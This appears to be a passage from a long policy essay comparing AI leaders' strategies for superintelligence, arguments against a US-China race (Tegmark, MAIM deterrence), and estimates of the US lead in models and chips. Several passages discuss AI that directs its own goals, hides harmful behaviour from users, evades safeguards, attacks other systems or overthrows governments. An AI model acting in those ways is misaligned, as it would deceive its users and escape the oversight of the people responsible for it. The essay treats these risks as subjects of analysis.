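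Zuckerberg applies the same theory to AI systems. He wants many agents with different goals to compete and check one another, and several laboratories to build models with different values. He thinks the most dangerous thing a laboratory could do is train powerful models and keep them for itself, because no other system could then check them. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, read his essay as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic, although Altman has also argued for many AI systems over one.

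Zuckerberg sees that recursive self-improvement could undo this balance. He supposes that an AI working on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. It could then outweigh all other systems combined while using only a small part of the world's computing power. An AI that gets *m* times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power as the others do would outweigh them once its share of the world's computing power exceeded 1/(*m* + 1). That share is about 1% for a hundredfold gain and 9% for a tenfold gain.

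He offers two remedies. The first is that several laboratories might reach this stage at around the same time, so that none leads alone. The second is that companies that want to give people power should together build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while leaving a significant majority of that capacity under people's direction.

By Zuckerberg's own figure, the second remedy would not be enough. If people directed 90% of the world's computing power and self-improving systems with a hundredfold advantage used the other 10%, those systems would have 1,000 units of effective power against the people's 90. The balance would hold only if the efficiency gains quickly reached everyone else's computers. He says elsewhere in the essay that rivals copy innovations within months, but that might be too long if the systems kept improving.

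He is also unusually relaxed about the goals these systems might have. He thinks an AI that improves itself will by definition direct its own goals, and that this is not harmful in itself as long as people hold the balance of power. In his view, laboratories should monitor such systems and respond together to any sign of harmful behaviour.

He argues that billions of people will not trust an ordinary agent with their private affairs unless it serves their interests, so if billions do use one, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. But people often rely on products that work against their interests in ways they don't notice, and a superintelligent agent could presumably hide such behaviour better than any earlier product.

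Elon Musk made an early version of the argument for many AI systems in December 2015, when he and Altman co-founded OpenAI with others. He told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against the misuse of AI was for as many people as possible to have it, so that no one person or small group could gain an AI superpower. Altman added that many AIs would be more likely to stop the occasional bad actor than a single AI far more powerful than the rest.

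By July 2023, when Musk introduced xAI, he was putting more weight on the AI's character. He said a maximally curious AI would be good for humanity because it would find a world with people more interesting than one without them. Zuckerberg's checks are meant to make it unnecessary to bet on one system's motives. The bet is also weak, since a curious mind might study people without letting them run their own affairs. xAI did add another competitor, in line with the 2015 argument for more competitors.

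### Suleyman: AI that stays subordinate

Suleyman rejects the idea that an AI can safely direct its own goals. He co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now leads Microsoft AI. In November 2025 he announced a team to build superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had previously barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train.

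*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines the goal of Microsoft's superintelligence team as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. The systems would work on particular problems, mostly within one field, with real limits on their autonomy. Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to AGI. In a shorter article for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he writes that AI must forever remain "unequivocally subordinate to humanity". In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he says that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

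Suleyman argues that developers must separately contain an AI, by securing and controlling it, and align it, so that it cares enough about people not to harm them. Because the AI keeps improving, they and every other company and government must keep doing both forever. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring account of how to do this. He proposes limiting AI to particular fields to get most of the benefits without first solving the whole problem.

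Medicine is his main example. He says that MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system, solved 85% of the difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20% at best and ordered more expensive tests. The result supports his claim that AI can be extremely useful within one field. It is weaker support for building specialised AI, because MAI-DxO coordinates general-purpose language models, and a limited product may still depend on a general model that somebody has to contain.

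An AI that only found weaknesses in software would fit Suleyman's preference for systems specialised in a single field, but it could still give its owner power over everyone whose computers it could break into. Keeping AI under human control therefore does not settle which people should control it. Suleyman asks who gets to judge whether developers are working for humanity, but he names no institution to do it. He welcomes oversight and says companies and governments must coordinate, since developers of less safe superintelligence may be able to move faster. In practice, his vision would leave power with companies like Microsoft until governments took some of it.

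Suleyman and Zuckerberg both expect everybody to have a cheap personal assistant. Suleyman's would push back when it judged that to be in the user's best interests, whereas Zuckerberg criticises a rival's model for refusing, on ethical grounds, to help with a letter. Suleyman's version might stop someone from making a terrible decision, but it gives the company more say over which decisions count as terrible.

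### Hassabis: one regulator, then common standards

Hassabis gives institutions the largest role. He has compared the one he wants to several existing bodies, which would distribute power very differently.

| Comparison | What the original does | What an AI version would mean |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | European and other states jointly fund a physics laboratory near Geneva. | The best researchers would take the last steps to AGI together. |
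| FINRA | An industry-funded body polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. | An American body would test the leading models, mostly at the companies' expense. |
| IAEA | An international agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects its use. | Many developers would remain, under common safeguards. |

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. New Savanna (2026) quotes him replying "I think so" and mentioning his old dream of an "international CERN equivalent for AI". Such a laboratory would end the race between companies' laboratories by merging them for the final stage. It would also come closest to a single centre of power, so it would matter greatly who governed it and who could use what it built.

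By April he thought this harder to achieve. Fortune (2026) reports that he told an audience Google DeepMind was now only one among five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories, and that geopolitics made international cooperation very hard. In a June conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published, he warned of a "race to the bottom" among laboratories and wanted regulation that could keep pace with them.

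His detailed plan came in July. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes that the United States set up a standards body on the model of FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether it is open or closed. All other models are exempt.
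2. Developers voluntarily hand over frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards.
3. It updates its tests, perhaps every three months at first, and eventually writes secret ones so that companies cannot train their models to pass.
4. Once the testing has proved reliable, passing becomes a condition for deployment in the American market.
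5. If the danger is serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis adds that the watchdog would answer to the US government and that most of its board members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He hoped it would be running before the end of the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published a month earlier, Amodei also called for tests before release, but by a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft. An industry-funded body could pay experts more than a government agency and change its tests faster. It would also depend on money from the companies it judges, so its board's independence would matter a great deal.

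The plan has two larger gaps. First, the proposed body's main power would be to keep a model off the American market, which would do little about an open model that anybody could download from a foreign website. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous abilities could be in open models beyond any government's control. Second, the tests come before release, so a laboratory could use a model internally for months without submitting it. This danger worries Zuckerberg most, and only the slowdown power would address it. Hassabis says that power could be added if necessary but does not say how the body would enforce a slowdown.

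Hassabis wants the arrangement to extend beyond the United States. He calls it a starting point for shared international standards that would manage the worst risks and give everyone access to AI's benefits. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) reports that, in talks with other leaders, he compared the body's eventual international role with that of the IAEA. In August he gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

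Hassabis repeated the call at a summit in Dublin on 14 October. Infobae's *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026) reports that he wanted an international body to set standards through a certification process that is proportionate to the risks and can change quickly. He called recent attacks by AI agents early warnings, and said serious incidents could follow within one or two years unless companies and governments did more.

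Later that month Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) quoted him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and presented this as being in tension with the Dublin speech. The two views are compatible when read with the July plan, which makes the tests compulsory only after they have been shown to work. Timing is the harder problem, because in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* he expects AGI within two to three years, less time than the IAEA needed to get started.

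### Chinese developers: open models and few clouds

American executives often say that competition from Chinese developers makes speed necessary. In a July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated into English, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that secrecy protects a company only for a while, since OpenAI's closed models had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learned. He also said the company would not close its models and hoped other firms would build products on them.

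Liang also had a national motive. He thought China had long benefited from inventions made elsewhere and, as it grew richer, should contribute some of its own. Publishing research would also earn DeepSeek respect and help it attract talented people. He said DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which supports Amodei's claim that export controls matter.

Liang and Zuckerberg made nearly the same argument that month, that closed models do not keep rivals out for long. If they are right, any lead democracies have in models would be short-lived, and a lasting advantage would have to come from chips, datacenters and skilled people.

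Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, spoke more directly about superintelligence at the company's cloud computing conference in September 2025. He considered AGI a certainty and only the first step toward a superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba would keep publishing its Qwen models, which he hoped would do for AI what Android, Google's open operating system, did for phones. But he predicted that the world might end up with only five or six giant cloud computing platforms. Anyone could then have the model, but most people would have to rent the computers that run it from one of those few companies, and Wu wants Alibaba to be among them.

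Even when a Chinese company publishes its models openly, the Chinese state can tell it what they may say, and perhaps one day whether it may publish them at all. But open publication limits what the state can do to users elsewhere. Beijing cannot take back a Qwen model that a hospital in Kenya has downloaded, and the hospital's engineers can try to remove the censorship.

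## The case against racing for a lead

Most of the company leaders described so far want America and its allies to stay ahead in AI, even where they disagree about who should use it. Some researchers and commentators think nobody should try for a decisive lead. They argue that a race could produce an AI nobody controls, that each side will mistake the other's precautions for threats, and that a rival would attack the leader's datacenters before letting it win. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so one may be wrong even if another is right.

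### A race with no winner

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the essay with the subtitle *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark distinguishes an arms race from a suicide race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. In a suicide race, both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because:

1. Developers will probably build AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, before anyone knows how to align or control it.
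2. If the West scales up quickly in order to win, China will almost certainly do the same.
3. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
4. An AGI that nobody controls would overthrow every government, including the winner's.

Instead of Amodei's "eternal 1991", he expects an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Tegmark says that expert forecasts of AGI have moved decades closer while alignment has proved harder than researchers expected. He thinks most alignment work trains a model not to say bad things, rather than not to have bad goals. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 give this premise some support, though they were a long way from taking power.

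Tegmark wants companies to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. Governments would set safety standards for it, as they do for medicines and aircraft. A jet engine must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour of use, and he thinks AGI developers should have to give a similar numerical guarantee. The rules would cover development as well as release, as rules do for research that could start a pandemic.

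His plan starts with each government's self-interest rather than a treaty. He argues that neither Washington nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a domestic company to build something that could overthrow it, so each would restrain its own companies. The two could then align their standards and press other countries to adopt them. He thinks tool AI can deliver most of what people want, including better medicine and safer roads, so waiting a couple of decades for AGI would be worth it. The plan resembles Suleyman's preference for AI that works within particular fields, with a regulator to enforce the limits.

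### Would the other side stop?

The essay drew long replies on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk. Several commenters thought Tegmark had avoided the problem by defining "tool AI" as whatever people can control. People can clearly control AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, but a general assistant is a much harder case. One commenter warned that such an assistant could help a user build a dangerous AI. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted assistants. That is a large concession now that the leading companies sell agents that work for hours on their own.

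Another commenter doubted that governments could enforce the plan. Even if they stopped the biggest training runs, better algorithms and cheaper hardware might bring AGI within reach of small datacenters, and then of home computers, within about ten years. Governments would have to watch ever smaller machines and eventually confiscate some of them. OpenAI had raised much the same problem in 2023, saying that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance.

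The most important objection is that racing can be rational even when it is very dangerous. As one commenter noted, America's best choice depends on how likely the AI is to take over, how bad a Chinese victory would be, and whether China would hold back if America did. Suppose, for illustration, that America values winning with a controlled AI at 100, both countries building only AI tools at 60, a Chinese victory at 0, and a loss of control at −100. Suppose also that if America races, China races too, and each is equally likely to finish first.

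Let *d* be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, and *r* the chance that China races even if America holds back. Racing is then worth 50 − 150 × *d*, and holding back is worth 60 × (1 − *r*) − 100 × *r* × *d*.

| Chance of losing control (*d*) | Racing is better if the chance that China races anyway (*r*) is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 90% | 97% |

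Tegmark puts *d* high, so on these figures America should hold back unless it is almost certain that China will race. Someone who thinks *d* is 10% and *r* is 80% should race. The table somewhat favors racing because it assumes that *d* is the same whether one country races or two. If China would work more slowly and carefully without a competitor, the case for holding back is stronger.

One commenter suspected that Amodei considers lasting authoritarianism much more likely than a loss of control. Fear of a Chinese victory can also weaken the case for racing, because racing guarantees a competitor that may win. If a Chinese victory also counts as −100, the threshold for *r* falls from 77% to 69% when *d* is 50%, but rises from 36% to 44% when *d* is 10%. Tegmark replied that even people who fear tyranny more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it.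 He would rather both countries stuck to controllable tools and kept the existing nuclear standoff.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei disputes Tegmark's estimate of the danger. Many pessimists argue that an AI trained on a wide range of tasks will learn that power helps with all of them, and will therefore seek it. Amodei thinks this mistakes a loose argument about incentives for proof. He says AI models are less single-minded than the argument assumes, since they pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from. He accepts that a capable AI could behave in strange, persistent and destructive ways, for example if it concluded that it was in a video game whose aim was to defeat every other player. He calls misalignment a real risk, but does not think theory alone shows that it is inevitable or even probable.

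He is surer about China. If every company in the democracies stopped, he writes, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he sees no way to enforce an agreement. In that essay he proposed to deny them chips and use the time gained to build AI more carefully, though by September he was asking companies to slow down. He says little about Tegmark's claim that the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to fear an AI it cannot control. There is little evidence either way. Alibaba's chief executive was able to announce superintelligence as a goal in 2025, which suggests that Beijing was not yet worried enough to forbid it, but American companies were also free to announce that goal.

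### Defence that looks like attack

Even if developers could control AI perfectly, a race might still end in war through the security dilemma. A state that feels unsafe builds up its forces. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the motive, so it builds up too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up poorer and in more danger, although neither wanted a fight. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

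AI may meet both conditions. Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology. He is more hopeful about cyberdefence, but adds in a footnote that if one country had the most powerful AI, others could not defend themselves. It is also hard to tell what a datacenter is for, since the same one can be used to search for new medicines and for weaknesses in foreign power grids on the same day.

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (2026) applies the security dilemma to Amodei, complaining that he never discusses it and that by stressing hostility to China he raises the risk of the conflict he fears. The complaint is stronger if one reads his proposals as an official in Beijing might. He wants democracies to outclass autocracies militarily, deny them chips and use intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" them from within. He also suggests that people may not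 be able to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Amodei sees this as defending free societies, but the official would see preparations to overthrow his government, and would be partly right. In a pure security dilemma neither side wants to change the other, so each could in principle reassure its rival. The entente strategy aims at political change, which makes reassurance much harder.

The magazine also objects to sorting countries into democracies and autocracies. It argues that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, while other countries should ask whether that government is aggressive abroad. By this test, it considers the United States far more dangerous than China, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 2001 and the seizure of Venezuela's president.

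The distinction is sound, but the comparison is weaker. A country's past conduct is a poor guide to what it would do with much more power, and one of Tegmark's commenters wondered whether China has fought less simply because it has been weaker. The article also leaves out Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. Amodei names cyberattacks on Taiwan as one reason to arm democracies. He also wants to prevent AI-enabled repression inside China and in the countries that buy its surveillance technology.

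The magazine worries about the word "entente" itself, because it recalls the alliance of France, Russia and Britain before the First World War. It draws the lesson that two armed blocs can turn a local incident into a world war. But two armed blocs also faced each other in Europe for some forty years after 1949 without fighting. One difference is that in 1914 many generals believed the side that moved first would win, whereas both superpowers later came to believe that nuclear weapons made striking first suicidal. If AI systems can build better AI systems, a head start could be decisive, and an AI race would then resemble 1914 more than the Cold War.

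Amodei answers part of this objection in another footnote. He says China is determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another", so selling it American chips would not make it stop. If he is right, export controls provoke China less than critics suppose. But a coalition seeking military superiority might still push China to put AI into its weapons sooner, or to take more risks with them.

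Current Affairs would rather have the two countries agree on a careful framework and give the United Nations more power to regulate technology, but it does not explain how either would check that the other was complying. Concern about instability extends beyond the left. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, uses commissioned work by specialists to examine how the AGI race could destabilise relations between states.

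### Sabotage before the finish

A frightened rival could also attack the leader's AI projects instead of trying to match them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect such attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt had co-written the Hoover essay calling for "democratic advantage" three months before the paper, and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's head of AI. The three call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first.

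Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with the only superhuman AI scientists could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and perhaps escape nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully. But they could disable the project, because the most advanced AI needs enormous datacenters that are hard to hide underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. So they would threaten to do so, first through espionage and cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with missiles. Knowing this, no state would make an open bid for dominance.

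MAD threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to make the threat stable through several measures:

- Rivals tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage. The clearest case is AI that designs its own successors with no human involvement.
- They agree in advance on a ladder of responses, so that nobody begins with missiles.
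- They build datacenters away from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.
- They allow inspections, which could in time supplement each side's own spying and sabotage.

The risk of attack by a rival would undermine the entente strategy even if AI proved perfectly controllable. Tegmark argues that the danger comes from machines that escape control, but a rival has more to fear from an AI that does exactly what the coalition wants. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei on turning a temporary lead into a "durable advantage" as evidence that companies are planning to dominate, and they say states can consider the pursuit of dominance an act of war. Limiting a rival's chips would not remove this risk, because China can fire missiles and break into computers without the best AI chips, and falling behind would give it more reason to do so.

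Amodei's view of nuclear deterrence makes the problem worse. He doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably protect a country from powerful AI, and gives this as a reason for democracies not to let autocracies get ahead. But Russia and China also rely on nuclear weapons, so if he is right, they have the same reason to fear the coalition's AI. He comes close to this point in a footnote, warning that different judgements about whether the deterrent still works could destabilise the nuclear balance. His remedy is for nuclear-armed democracies to secure their own weapons better, which would not reassure a rival.

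MAIM has many critics, and the most detailed objection is that states may misjudge each other's progress toward superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold makes it in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and watch datacenters, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which is why DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials in Washington. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and order an attack. They might also miss a real breakthrough until it was too late. Since each side knows that the other may misjudge it, each has a reason to strike first. A state spying to measure a rival's progress also looks much like one trying to steal its secrets.

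Others doubt that the threat would work. Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether any state could gain a decisive advantage when America and China are probably only months apart, and whether governments would have the foresight to act. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can still push a determined racer towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection. A stronger reply would be that if the threat covers only AI that improves itself without people, a state that complies keeps the rest of its programme. That works only if rivals can tell that kind of AI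 from the rest, which Arnold doubts.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Taken literally, this is too strong, because every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose at random. The more serious worry is that each side might sometimes attack in equilibrium.

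Most of these objections don't justify the entente strategy. If rivals are likely to misread each other and strike too early, bidding for dominance becomes more dangerous, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that any race to superintelligence has this problem. Evidence that states rarely dare to attack a strong rival would help Amodei's case more. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on American datacenters would be an attack on a nuclear power. Secret sabotage would carry less risk, though, and a government that expected to lose its independence might accept more risk.

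Two of the RAND commentators have since helped develop alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, warn against protections for AI projects that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Nuclear history supports both views. Missiles hidden in submarines made the Cold War calmer because neither side could hope to destroy them in a first strike. But in 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences, because a state that felt protected might be tempted to attack. A well-protected datacenter could have either effect, depending on whether the rival believes its owner is only guarding it or using it to win.

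## How large the lead is and whether it can last

The size of the American lead matters to critics of the race as well as its supporters, because a rival two months behind has less reason to sabotage a datacenter than one two years behind. The entente strategy works only if the lead is real, lasts until the coalition can use it, and gives the coalition's members military or economic power. American models have been ahead overall since 2023, usually by four to eight months. It is much less clear whether the lead will grow, or how much advantage a few months provides.

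### Measuring the lag

Analysts usually state the gap as a lag in months. They take a Chinese model, find the first American model that did about as well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. In July CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In late November Tom's Hardware cited a newer Epoch comparison in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

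| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models on the index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on the index | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Two open-weight Chinese models and closed models on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
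| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models are not all Chinese, but the two that AISI thought most likely to lead the field were.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two tests with non-public questions. On a mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI also places models on a common scale, on which a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

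Gaps in test scores are harder to interpret than gaps in months, because they don't show how long the weaker side would need to catch up. In October Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the gap had shrunk from 9% in May. The 3% is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single test, LiveBench, and the difference in ability could still be large if the remaining questions are the hardest. A month later Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on another index, whose methods had recently changed.

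Rankings can also change within weeks. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this result with the estimates of a six-to-12-month lead that had comforted American officials. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released newer models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models. The Axios headline was therefore premature, but Kimi K3 showed that a Chinese company could briefly come close to the frontier.

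A lag in months measures how long Chinese developers took to reach a level that American developers had already reached, and the next step may be harder. AISI found that open models had narrowed the gap in hacking ability, which was between 6 and 10 months in 2025, but warned that this did not predict whether they would match the latest gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The measure also leaves out models that companies use only internally, so the real lead could be larger than the measured one.

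### Chips and copied models

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, plentiful energy and enough data, but are held back by a lack of computing power. In its paper on the two versions of 2028, it says Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These figures match those McGuire (2025) published five months earlier in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for the Council on Foreign Relations.

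McGuire reached these figures by deliberately assuming that Huawei would do very well, making two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His middle case assumes half as many chips, and in it Huawei's share is below 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic used the estimate more favourable to Huawei but did not mention the assumption behind it.

Epoch AI later reached much the same share for 2026 using a different method. It estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that each Huawei chip has roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip on paper. Huawei would therefore produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6% even at the favourable end of Epoch's estimates. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If it had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth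 memory, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

These percentages compare what two companies make in a year. They don't measure the computing power available to Chinese developers, who can also use chips that China bought earlier, smuggled in or rents abroad. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, an advantage of about three to one before allowing for the better quality of American chips.

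Anthropic's largest figure, that America could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, assumes tighter restrictions. Anthropic credits it to "one study", which it does not name. Estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also depend heavily on policy. It calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no chip exports and no smuggling. Approving sales of the B30A, a more advanced Nvidia chip designed for China, would cut that to less than four times.

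A rough calculation connects these ratios to the lag. McGuire says that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Suppose that capability depended only on computing power and that each country put the same share of its chips into its largest run. A country with 1/4.2 of the leader's chips would then be a year behind, and other ratios would imply these lags:

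| American advantage in computing power | What the figure describes | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Chips in each country at the end of 2025 | 9 months |
| 11 times | Access if America tightens its controls | 20 months |
| 25 times | Nvidia's output in 2026 against Huawei's | 27 months |
| 31 times | Chips obtained in 2026 with no exports or smuggling | 29 months |

The measured lag is closest to the one in the first row. Chinese developers perform as if they had about a third of America's computing power, which is far more than Huawei could supply. They may have more chips than Huawei makes, use them more efficiently, or copy American models. Anthropic might think a lead of 12 to 24 months possible because, by this calculation, an 11-fold advantage in computing power would produce a lead within that range.

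There is evidence that Chinese developers get around the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If proven, that amount is still far below the $100 billion that Amodei thought smugglers would struggle to hide. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian datacenters. This was legal at the time because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

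Distillation can save a lab much of the cost of research. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and America's cybersecurity agency also said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese labs dispute how much of their progress came from distillation.

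The number of exchanges doesn't settle that dispute, because it measures the effort to copy Claude, not how much the copies improved. Kimi K3's results are some evidence that copying has limits. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why the model lagged so far behind at writing software exploits. This is plausible, since a student model will learn least about subjects its teacher refuses to discuss.

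### What American rules allow

In October 2022 the United States banned the export to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. The Trump administration loosened this policy on 8 December 2025, announcing that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200. McGuire calculates that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could previously sell to China. On 2 December, Anthropic's head of national security had urged senators on the company's behalf to oppose such sales (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He warned that allowing them could be a mistake like letting China into the World Trade Organization.

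In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider export licences case by case. IFP (2026) estimated that the new rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make at home that year. Epoch estimated that a million H200s would provide only slightly more computing power than Huawei's 2026 output, which equals about 880,000 of Nvidia's older but similar H100 chips. The estimates presumably differ because much of Huawei's output relies on foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. McGuire thought that exporting three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

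Members of Congress were trying to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted that Washington was sending mixed signals by reopening sales of powerful chips while considering how to restrict the use of chips that stayed abroad.

The licences may have mattered less than either side expected. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei and told investors to expect nothing from future approvals, according to the trade publication Forkast. By late November the Commerce Department had also tightened the rules for datacenters that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM, had delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced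 chips, and a Bloomberg report that datacenters in Southeast Asia now had spare capacity. Chinese companies can still apply to buy H200s, but renting better chips in Southeast Asia is now harder.

Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to about nine months if the new rules and stronger defences against distillation both slow Chinese developers. That would still be less than the 12 months at the bottom of Anthropic's range.

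### Whether the gap can grow

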